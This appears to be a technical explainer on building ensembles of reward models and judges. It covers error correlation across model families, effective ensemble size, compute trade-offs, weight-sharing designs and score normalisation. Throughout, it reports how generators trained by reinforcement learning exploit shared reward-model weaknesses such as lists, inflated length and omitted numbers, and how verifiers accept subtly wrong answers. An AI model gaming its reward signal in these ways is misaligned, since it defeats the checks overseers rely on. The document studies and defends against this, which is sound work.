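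### What every member rewarded

After reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the outputs had drifted from both the original generator and the preference data. They found several that the ensemble had not stopped:

- In dialogue, the share of replies containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. This happened with three of the five members used alone, and also with the ensemble.
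- Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles of either type barely helped on this task.

The members in this test had different pretraining seeds, which was the strongest version of the ensemble. Length illustrates why they still agreed. In the preference data, the better summary was slightly longer on average. Suppose each of five members learns from this that ten extra words are worth about 0.1 points, with small differences between members. Every member then adds about 0.6 points to a summary with 60 extra words, which is well past the point where length helps. Their disagreement also grows with length, but all five score the summary too high.

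Now suppose the data don't show whether some other feature, such as opening with a question, makes a summary better. Each member then learns a small positive or negative weight for it by chance. On an output that exaggerates the feature, some members score too high and others too low, so averaging removes much of the error. Averaging doesn't remove errors from a trend that all the members learned correctly from the data and then applied too far.

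Earlier work on ensembles, which Eisenstein and colleagues cite, fits this account. It found that disagreement between models is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between two classes, but that the models disagree too little on inputs far from the training data. Search and reinforcement learning push outputs far from that data.

The members' preference for lists is harder to explain. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so raters had not visibly favoured them. The members may have learned to reward something lists tend to have, such as the appearance of thoroughness, or picked up the preference from the corpus they all shared. Pretraining with another seed would not remove either cause.

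### Model families

Reward models built on different model families can differ in architecture, corpus and later training at once. For most developers, using existing families is also cheaper than pretraining again with new seeds, because other organisations have already paid for the pretraining. Mixing families can keep the ensemble's members from sharing errors that come from one company's corpus or methods, but not errors that come from text nearly every company trains on or from preference data that several reward models share.

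Most of the evidence on how much model families differ in practice concerns language models that answer questions or act as prompted judges. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, one from each of seven families, on whether product descriptions supported claims about the products. Each model used three prompts, which made 21 judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Since each family had only one model, the first figure compares a model with itself under a different prompt. The errors of two different models from one company might be less correlated.

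The correlation across families could be somewhat higher than 0.34, because the data may have counted judges as right when most of them made the same mistake. Experts reviewed a label only when the panel's majority disagreed with the program that had generated the label, and 89% of labels went unreviewed. An expert checked a sample of 400 of these and overturned 3%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at far more models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer. The rate averaged 60% over 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Over 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it averaged 42%, compared with 13% at random.

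More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. Origin matters more in the Hugging Face data, where a shared company adds about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy adds about 5.

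Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are right:

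κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each answers at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what unrelated errors would produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and each question has k options, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

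A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. A negative κ means they agree less often than unrelated models would.

The measure also works for reward models. A labelled pair of responses is a question with two options. The Bradley-Terry formula can turn the difference between a member's two scores into a probability, or one can count which response each member scores higher. Suppose two members each pick the better response in 80% of pairs, and both pick the same response in 80% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, of pairs, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. When members are equally accurate and we count picks rather than use probabilities, κ equals the error correlation ρ.

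Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. κ rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

Some of this convergence could come from wrong answer keys. When a key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake, and such questions become a larger share of the remaining "errors" as models improve. Even so, reward models usually start from these language models, so it isn't safe to assume that a reward model from a new family will make unrelated errors.

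A scorer's similarity to the generator also matters. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, compared with 41%).

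### Kinds of checker

A trained reward model gets its standards from preference data, while a prompted judge gets them from written instructions and its general training. Combining the two can expose errors that come from the preference data. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, revealed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning than evaluation with a model that was.

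A different design doesn't guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" with three prompted judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, so in that respect they are closer to reward models than to prompted judges.

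The 12 most confident errors of each decision model on each of seven datasets were compared with the prompted judges' verdicts on the same items. For Jev, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts matched its wrong answer. The judges gave that answer 50.3% of the time on other items with the same criterion and the same correct grade. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Not all of these are clear mistakes. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have missed conventions that the raters followed but the written criteria left out. Shared training is another possible cause, since some of the Decider's training labels came from a sibling of GPT-5.6 Luna. Combining the verdicts helped little, and the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's.

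Programs such as unit tests and proof checkers are the checkers that differ most from neural reward models. Tone, length and confident wording don't affect them, so they can catch mistakes that neural networks of every family make. They make other mistakes, such as passing code that fails on an untested input or rejecting a right answer in an unexpected format. They also can't judge whether a reply is tactful or whether a summary picks out the important points.

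A simple program can catch a known exploit even when no program can judge quality. Eisenstein and colleagues counted the lists with a regular expression, a text-matching rule that takes almost no compute to run. A length limit would have caught the longest summaries. But somebody has to discover an exploit before writing a rule for it, and the generator may then produce another.

### Accuracy against difference

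If the most accurate reward models also make the most similar mistakes, choosing the top few from a leaderboard is a poor way to build an ensemble. Choosing the models whose mistakes are least like the others' is worse, because a model that scores at random would meet that criterion.

For two members the trade-off is easy to calculate. Put their scores on a common scale and let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of their errors. The equal-weight mean then has error variance

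(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)/4.

This is lower than the first member's own variance, s₁², when

s₂/s₁ < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ.

If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, adding the second helps even if its typical error is up to 1.73 times the first's. This limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9, so a second model that makes almost the same errors helps only if it is nearly as accurate as the first.

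Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of two reward models, and the first model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the second model is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, the error variance of the average is 0.90. If the second model's errors are 20% larger but the correlation is only 0.3, the variance is 0.79, so the less accurate model is the better choice. Noisy members need more caution under heavy search, especially if their errors are heavy-tailed, because search favours the outputs they overrate most.

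In the product-label results from Scarinci and colleagues, majority votes of three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time on average, clearly better than the 89.9% average for three prompts to one model. But single judges ranged from 76.3% to 92.1%, so the best one alone beat an average trio from different families. The best trio reached 93.4%, and all seven families with one prompt each reached 93.2%. Adding weaker families to a good trio gained nothing, though picking the best trio after seeing the results slightly inflates its score.

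Adding a scorer that makes different mistakes can fail to improve accuracy, as one dataset in the decision-model study shows. On essays by English learners, the prompted judges repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than expected, but they matched the human grade 14–30% of the time, compared with 47% for the Decider. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending the Decider's least confident verdicts to a prompted judge. Even with the best possible threshold, this was 3.7 points less accurate than using the Decider alone with a differently worded question. Gemini, the strongest of the three judges, was right on only 9.4% of the items that the Decider got wrong.

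Choosing ensemble members also means choosing their size. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds won 85.0% of the time on Reddit summaries, compared with 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. On dialogue, the ensemble won 79.2% of the time and the single model 77.9%. The ensemble has somewhat more parameters in total, so the two options need roughly the same compute.

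### A selection procedure

The calculations above need error rates and correlations for the actual candidates, on the kind of outputs that the ensemble will face. Ordinary validation data won't do, since the 25 T5 reward models looked nearly interchangeable on it. A practical procedure is:

1. Collect candidates from at least three model families, preferably not the generator's. Check which base model and preference data each one used, because reward models with different names may share both.
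2. Have the generator write 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, and let every candidate pick its favourite. Pair each pick with a random answer to the same prompt.
3. Label the better answer in each pair using an anchor, such as a test suite or careful human raters. Hide which answer was the pick.
4. Measure each candidate's accuracy on the picks of the other candidates. A candidate always prefers its own picks, so including them would distort the result. Drop any candidate that is close to chance.
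5. For every two remaining candidates, calculate the error correlation on pairs that neither of them picked. With 400 such pairs the margin of error is about 0.1 either way, so a correlation of 0.35 is not clearly better than one of 0.40.
6. Start with the most accurate candidate. Add whichever one most improves the combined score's accuracy on half of the labelled prompts, and confirm the improvement on the other half. Repeat until the gain disappears.
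7. Read the pairs that every chosen member got wrong. If they have something in common, such as length or a favourite format, look for a member with different preference data or write a program that checks for it.

If labels are scarce, you can roughly screen the candidate reward models before step 3 by standardising their scores and comparing the score each model gives its own picks with the scores the other models give them. A small drop suggests that two models share errors. A large drop could mean that they make different errors, or just that one of them scores at random.

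## Deciding how many reward models to run

Each reward model added to an ensemble takes about as much compute to run as the first, and it removes less error than the one before it. How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on the error correlation ρ. At the correlations researchers have measured between language models acting as judges, most of the benefit comes from the first three to five members.

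### How much error averaging removes

Suppose J members score an output, each member's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is made up of J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by J and therefore its variance by J²:

Var(average error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

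The same expression can be written as σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. Here ρσ² is the variance of the shared error, and only the (1 − ρ)σ² from the members' own errors shrinks as J grows. Averaging two members removes half of that part, averaging four removes three quarters, and averaging nine removes 89%, whatever the correlation.

With unrelated errors the average would have variance σ²/J. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of members, which is how many unrelated members would be as precise as the J correlated ones:

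effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

As J grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.4 the values are:

| Members (J) | Error variance of the average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 σ² | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.55 σ² | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.52 σ² | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.47 σ² | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0.40 σ² | 2.5 |

Going from one member to four cuts the typical error (the standard deviation) by 26%. Going from four to nine cuts it by only 8%. If ρ were 0.1, nine members would reduce the variance to 0.20 σ², compared with 0.33 σ² for four, so a large ensemble makes more sense when its members make different mistakes.

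Real reward models are not equally noisy or equally correlated, but the formula still holds on average. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) shows that if σ² is the average variance in a pool of models and ρσ² is the average covariance, the formula gives the exact expected variance for J models chosen at random from that pool. A carefully chosen set can have a lower variance.

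### Estimating the correlation

Measuring errors requires an anchor. The simplest data are pairs of responses with a trusted label for the better one, and a member is wrong on a pair if it scores the worse response higher. Let p₁ and p₂ be two members' error rates and p₁₂ the share of pairs that both get wrong. Then

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

This is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to errors coded as 0 or 1. If one member gets 100 of 400 pairs wrong, another gets 80 wrong, and they share 50 of those errors, the correlation is (0.125 − 0.05)/0.173, or 0.43. They would share only about 20 if their errors were independent. The ρ for the whole ensemble is the average over all pairs of members, so five members need ten such calculations.

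Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this method on a panel of nine language models and found that the estimate of the effective number stabilized at about 200 to 300 labelled items. The correlation of wrong picks is not exactly the same as the correlation of numerical errors, so if the ensemble averages scores and the anchor provides numerical ratings, it's better to work with the scores directly. This means subtracting each member's average score for the prompt, fitting a line that uses true quality to predict the remaining differences, and correlating the residuals.

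A common shortcut is to correlate the raw scores, which needs no labels. This overstates the error correlation ρ, because two good reward models both give high scores to good answers. If quality and error have equal variance, the raw scores have a correlation of 0.5 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.7 when ρ is 0.4.

Mistakes in the labels also raise the estimated correlation, just as wrong answer keys make language models look more alike than they are. Suppose two members make unrelated errors on 20% of pairs and 10% of the labels are wrong. Each member appears wrong on 26% of pairs, both appear wrong on 10%, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.17 although the true value is zero. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. When they estimated human opinion from five labels per item instead of 100, one of their measures of the panel's effective size fell by between 21% and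 34%.

As in the procedure for choosing members, the labelled pairs should include outputs that a best-of-n search has picked, because ordinary outputs alone will probably give too low a correlation.

### Panels of nine, 32 and three judges

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They classified pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

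Additional judges soon added little. The average effective number across all possible panels drawn from the nine judges was 1.45 for two judges, 1.69 for three, 1.96 for five and 2.18 for all nine. The best panel of five reached 2.17, almost matching the full panel, but that panel is easier to identify after seeing the results than before.

Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one, so voting was better than picking a judge at random but barely better than picking the best. According to Kohli's simulation, nine judges with the same individual error patterns but unrelated errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

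Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been unrelated, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, since the judges tended to fail together on items where people also disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

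Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them more alike, raising the average correlation to 0.46 and lowering the effective number to 1.9. It also made the panel slightly less accurate, although developers often let judges reason in the hope of more careful verdicts.

Li and colleagues ran panels of 32 judges on the same three collections of questions. By the same measure, these panels were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, which implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49. They were worth slightly less than Kohli's nine judges because the larger pool contained models whose errors were more alike. On a separate set of comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was worth only 1.7 votes.

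The count depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues also compared the share of judges choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. By squared error, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3, 3.7 and 3.4 randomly chosen people on the three datasets. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would add little, since the panels had already reached 94–96% of the projected ceiling. A third measure, based on how many different directions the judges' errors take, gave 4.2 to 6.5. It can rise while the average gets worse, so it's the wrong measure for deciding how many scores to average.

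Li and colleagues' results suggest that replacing members can help more than adding them. For panels of five and seven, they started with the most accurate judges and allowed up to two replacements. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and whose errors were 25–56% more diverse. The new judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy and replaced judges from the top six. The team chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

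Reward models produce scores, and in that respect the closest comparison is *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), in which 13 open-weight models rated responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The study combined the ratings with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' ratings. Error fell sharply between one judge and three. Adding a fourth judge changed the error by less than it varied between different committees of the same size, and the study tested no committees larger than four.

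Acharya and colleagues partly justify stopping at three judges by citing correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' raw scores, but raw-score correlations overstate how much the judges' errors overlap. They also measured the correlation between judges in whether a rating landed close to the reference rating. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.53, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones.

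The judges in all three studies were general language models following written instructions. Reward models may share more errors than these judges did if they are trained on the same human comparisons, and fewer if they are trained on different ones. Kohli's RewardBench test is the closest of these to a reward model's job, since judges choose the better of two responses. The average correlation there was 0.44, and nine judges were worth 2.0 independent votes. Coste and colleagues, who used trained reward models, also found that four or five members were enough. It seems reasonable to start with three or four members and add more only if the measured ρ is well below 0.4.

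### When every member has to accept

Some verifiers accept an output only if every reward model in the ensemble accepts it. The variance formula doesn't apply to this rule, and shared errors have a larger effect.

If four reward models each accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are unrelated, all four accept a wrong answer with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. But if every model accepts the same fifth of wrong answers, perhaps because those answers follow a popular but invalid argument, then each model accepts 12.5% of the remaining wrong answers to reach its overall 30%. All four then accept 20% + 80% × 0.125⁴ of wrong answers, or about 20%. Adding more models that share this error can't bring the rate below 20%.

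The ensemble also rejects some right answers. If the members' wrongful rejections are independent, all four accept a right answer with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. The table shows what happens to 100 answers from a generator that is right 60% of the time.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 54 | 12 | 82% |
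| Four members, unrelated errors | 39 | 0.3 | 99% |
| Four members, a fifth of wrong answers fool all | 39 | 8 | 83% |

In the last row, the developer runs four members and loses 15 right answers to block four wrong ones. Lowering each member's threshold would recover some of the right answers. For the group to accept 90% of right answers, each member would have to accept 97.4% alone, and would then also accept more wrong answers. A fair test compares the ensemble with a single member when both accept the same share of right answers.

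Pairwise correlations alone can't predict how a unanimity rule will perform. In the example, any two members' acceptances of wrong answers have a correlation of 0.58. The same correlation and 30% acceptance rate could also arise if wrong answers ranged smoothly from obvious to convincing. Under one standard model of that range, the beta distribution, four members would all accept 15% of wrong answers and eight would all accept 11%. Counting the labelled wrong answers that all the members accept is an easy way to find out which situation applies.

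Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, simulated a rule under which any verifier can reject an answer. A small classifier sorted inputs into ten classes, and each verifier had a blind region, covering 70% of the inputs, where it accepted any answer. Elsewhere it predicted the class itself and accepted only answers that matched. One verifier accepted 76% of wrong answers, while four with independently placed blind regions accepted 40%.

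The four blind regions overlap on only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the inputs. Rajput and colleagues attribute the difference between this and the measured 40% to mistakes that the verifiers made outside those regions. A rough calculation supports this. A verifier with a 76% false acceptance rate must accept about a fifth of the wrong answers outside its blind region. If all four verifiers accept the same fifth, their joint false acceptance rate is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2, or 39%. So even though the simulation made the main source of error independent, a smaller shared source accounted for many of the wrong answers that all four accepted.

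The simulation doesn't measure how large blind spots are in real models. Rajput and colleagues tested a real model, gpt-4o-mini, by having it check grade-school maths answers from generators of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. Stronger generators make subtler mistakes, so false acceptance rates and the share of wrong answers that every reward model accepts need to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

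### What another member costs

Each additional member takes more compute to train, but developers train it only once, and they can avoid training by using public reward models. They can also fine-tune members one after another on the same machines. Memory is a bigger constraint when the ensemble is running. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 14 gigabytes, so four take up 56. Reinforcement learning also needs memory for the generator, usually the original generator for the KL penalty, and whatever the training algorithm stores.

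Scoring n candidates with J members takes n × J passes through a reward model, so 16 candidates and four members take 64 passes. The compute for each pass is roughly proportional to the model's size and the length of the text. If the prompts are short, scoring a response with a 7-billion-parameter member takes about a tenth of the compute that a 70-billion-parameter generator used to write it. Four such members add about 40% to the compute used for generation, while four members as large as the generator would add about 400%.

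In best-of-n sampling, money spent on members can't be spent on candidates. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let true quality and each member's error be normally distributed with the same variance, let ρ be 0.4, and let generating a candidate cost ten times as much as scoring it once. The quality gain is then the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, multiplied by the correlation between the average score and true quality. With a fixed budget, enough for 16 candidates and one member, the results are:

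| Members | Candidates the budget allows | Expected quality gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.29 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.23 |

Three reward models do best, but two or four are nearly as good, and nine are worse than one. If scoring takes as much compute as generating, adding a second model cuts the number of candidates from 16 to 10 and the gain from 1.25 to 1.18, so a single model is better.

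The model assumes normal errors, so it leaves out the main reason for using an ensemble, which is to keep a candidate from winning because of one reward model's enormous mistake. Where members do make such mistakes, adding members helps more than the table shows. Reinforcement learning also changes the calculation, because thousands of rounds of training push the generator toward the reward models' weaknesses. The table is a better guide for modest best-of-n sampling than for long training runs.

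### Cheaper designs

Several designs reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs, most of them by sharing more weights among its members. The table compares these designs for J members.

| Design | Weights to store | Passes per candidate | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | J models | J | Depends on the models |
| Low-rank adapters | One model and J small add-ons | J | All the pretrained weights |
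| Several heads on one trunk | One model | 1 | Everything except the last layer |
| Averaged weights | One model | 1 | Pretraining, then merged into one |
| Last-layer uncertainty | One model and one matrix | 1 | There is only one member |
| Distilled ensemble | One model | 1 | One model imitates them all |
| Later members on survivors only | J models | Between 1 and J | Depends on the models |

**Low-rank adapters** leave the pretrained weights frozen and train a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction is the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five members that share the frozen weights therefore need hardly more memory than one. Adapters don't save much scoring time, because each one changes the calculations inside the network and needs its own pass. The members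 can differ only in their small corrections, so they will tend to share errors that come from pretraining.

**Several heads on one trunk** also save scoring time. The trunk is the body of the network, which turns a response into a list of numbers called features, and each head is a final layer that turns the features into a score. Each extra head adds only a few thousand weights. The heads can disagree about how much a feature matters, but no head can tell a sound proof from a convincing but flawed one if the trunk's features don't distinguish them.

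*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* compared three heads with three complete reward models, using the lowest of the three scores in each case. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. A generator trained against a single reward model showed the usual overoptimisation. Both ensembles did better and reached similar gold scores.

That is a good result for a design that needs one pass instead of three, but it isn't evidence that heads are independent. The full reward models probably shared many errors too, since they started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained on the same kind of data. The experiment covers only one dataset and one size of reward model, and it doesn't compare heads with reward models from different families. Replacing those with heads would lose more independence.

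**Averaging the weights** merges the members into a single model before scoring. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same pretrained model several times, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and in some runs from different checkpoints, then averaged each weight across the runs. This works because fine-tuning from a common start keeps the weights close together. Averaging the weights of two networks would normally produce nonsense, because they can store the same knowledge in different places. When the weights are close, the merged model's score is approximately the average of the members' scores, so merging removes about as much error as averaging their scores would.

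In a summarisation test, a generator trained against the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. The same prompted language model judged the comparisons and labelled the reward models' training data, so it may have shared some of their errors. Merging ten models delayed the fall in quality longer than merging two or six. With merging, each extra model requires another training run but no additional scoring.

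Ramé and colleagues also found that weight averaging was more robust to wrong preference labels than score averaging. They attribute this to each run memorising bad labels in its own way, while merging keeps mostly what the runs have in common. By the same reasoning, merging would preserve an error that every run learned. Weight averaging can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which are the members most likely to differ. It also leaves no separate scores to compare, so a developer can't use disagreement between members as a warning.

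**Last-layer uncertainty** uses a single reward model and estimates how poorly its training data covers each response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* cites work by Zhang and colleagues that does this with a Bayesian estimate. In standard Bayesian regression, if f is the feature vector of a response and A is the sum of ffᵀ over the training data plus a small constant on the diagonal, the uncertainty is proportional to √(fᵀA⁻¹f). For a feature vector of length one, this square root is 0.01 in a direction where A has the value 10,000 and 0.5 in a direction where A has the value 4.

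Estimating uncertainty from a reward model's trunk features takes almost no compute and can flag responses unlike the training data. But it adds no independent score, so the effective number of ensemble members remains one. If an exploit looks ordinary in those features, the uncertainty will be low even though the score is wrong.

**Distilling the ensemble** means having all the members score a large set of outputs and training one model to predict their average. Scoring then takes one pass, and the original members can come from any families. However, the new model becomes less reliable when search finds outputs unlike those it was trained on, and it has errors of its own that search can exploit. It would be sensible to keep the original members, rescore a sample of recent outputs with them, and retrain the new model when its scores diverge from their average.

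**Calling later members only on answers that earlier ones accepted** keeps the members separate. When every member has to accept, one rejection is enough to reject an answer, so the remaining members needn't run. In the earlier example with four members and unrelated errors, a right answer takes 3.4 calls on average and a wrong one 1.4. If 60% of answers are right, the average is 2.6 calls instead of four, and the decisions are the same.

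For best-of-n, a developer might score 64 candidates with the first member and pass only the top eight to the other three, which takes 88 calls instead of 256. Unlike in the accept-or-reject case, this shortcut can change the outcome. A good answer that the first member scores too low may miss the shortlist, and the shortlist will include the candidates that the first member overrates most. A larger shortlist reduces the first problem.

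If an ensemble scores each candidate by the lowest score any member gives it, one can skip some of the scoring without changing the winner. A candidate's ensemble score can't be higher than its score from the first member. So one can go down the first member's ranking, get the other members' scores for each candidate, and stop when the first member's score for the next candidate is below the best ensemble score so far. For example, if the first member gives its top three candidates 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1, and the first two have ensemble scores of 1.2 and 2.2, the search can stop there because no remaining candidate can have an ensemble score above 2.1.

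### One larger model instead

The money for several members could also buy one larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4 gives an error variance of 0.52σ², so a single model of the same total cost is more accurate if its typical error is less than 72% of a small member's. A larger model may also reduce errors that the small members share, which averaging can't do.

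For trained reward models, the T5 comparison in the previous section was roughly a tie. The evidence from prompted judges is mixed. Kohli's best single judge was right 95.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 92.7% for the panel of nine, and needed one call instead of nine. When Rajput and colleagues tested verifiers on hard maths problems, replacing gpt-4o-mini with a stronger model cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. One of the stronger verifiers, gpt-4.1, also rejected about 15% of right answers, going by the published rates.

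Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of each judge's ratings with random extreme values. Three judges with 38 billion parameters in total then had an error of 1.18 on the rating task, while a single judge with 675 billion had 1.55. This comparison measures protection against breakdowns, because only a committee can outvote a corrupted rating. On the same dataset, the judges failed to return a readable rating only 0.6% of the time. Without the added corruption, three of the four committees still had lower errors than the trend for single judges of the same total size, and the smallest committee was about level with it.

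A single large reward model also has only one set of weaknesses for search to exploit. One compromise is to pair it with a small reward model from another family. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the two-member calculation in the previous section shows that their equal-weight average beats the large model alone as long as the small model's typical error is less than 1.46 times the large model's.

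## Combining the scores into one

Averaging the members' scores treats a point from one reward model as equal to a point from another. Using the lowest or median score also requires the members to have the same zero point. Ordinary reward model training doesn't ensure a common scale or a common zero point.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Bradley-Terry training allows an arbitrary constant offset in each member's scores on each prompt. These offsets can't change which candidate has the highest mean, but they can change which has the highest minimum. Suppose member 1 gives responses X and Y scores of 1.0 and 0.0, and member 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The minimum is 0.2 for X and 0.0 for Y, so X wins. Subtracting 2 from both of member 2's scores doesn't affect its training loss, but the minimum becomes −1.8 for X and −1.5 for Y, so Y wins. Member 2 now decides the result alone, and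 member 1 might do so on another prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median meaningless when offsets differ between members. Penalties on disagreement have the same problem, since an offset makes members appear to disagree when they don't.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offset by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which sets zero at roughly the midpoint of the responses in the training pairs. Two reward models in the ensemble can still have different zeros if one was trained on comparisons of good responses and the other on comparisons of poor ones. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free offset, and Eisenstein and colleagues combined those without adjustment.

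Developers who use public reward models can't change how the models were trained, but they can standardise the scores. One way is to have the generator write, say, 16 ordinary responses to each prompt, average each member's scores for them, and subtract that average from the member's other scores on the same prompt. In best-of-n, this average can come from the candidates themselves. Each prompt needs its own average because the offset varies from prompt to prompt.

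It also helps to divide each member's scores by their typical spread on held-out outputs. With Bradley-Terry training, a one-point difference should correspond to a 73% preference, but an overconfident model exaggerates differences and would dominate the mean without this scaling.

Another common method rescales each member's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. One extreme score then squeezes all the others into a narrow range. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that is less sensitive to extreme scores because it sets the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1.

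Standardising scores within a prompt hides whether the whole set of candidates is bad. If all 16 responses are wrong, the best of them still gets a high standardised score. This is fine for picking the best response but not for deciding whether to accept it.

When the ensemble is used to accept or reject answers, it's better to calibrate each member's score to the probability that the answer is right. A developer can do this by fitting a curve for each member on labelled outputs. A calibrated score of 0.8 from any member then means an estimated 80% chance that the answer is right. However, the curve holds only for outputs like the labelled ones. If the labels come from ordinary outputs, the curve will overstate the chance that the highest-scoring output from a long search is right.

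The simplest calibration is a threshold that turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, but this discards information. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained logistic regressions to combine verifiers, the regressions were 2.9 to 6.4 percentage points more accurate with full scores than with votes, depending on the benchmark.

### Five rules and what they assume

Once the scores are comparable, the common rules for combining them are easy to calculate. In the table, the variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

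| Rule | Combined score | What it assumes about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the members' scores | Members' errors mostly cancel, and none is enormous |
| Median | Middle score | Fewer than half the members make a large error in the same direction |
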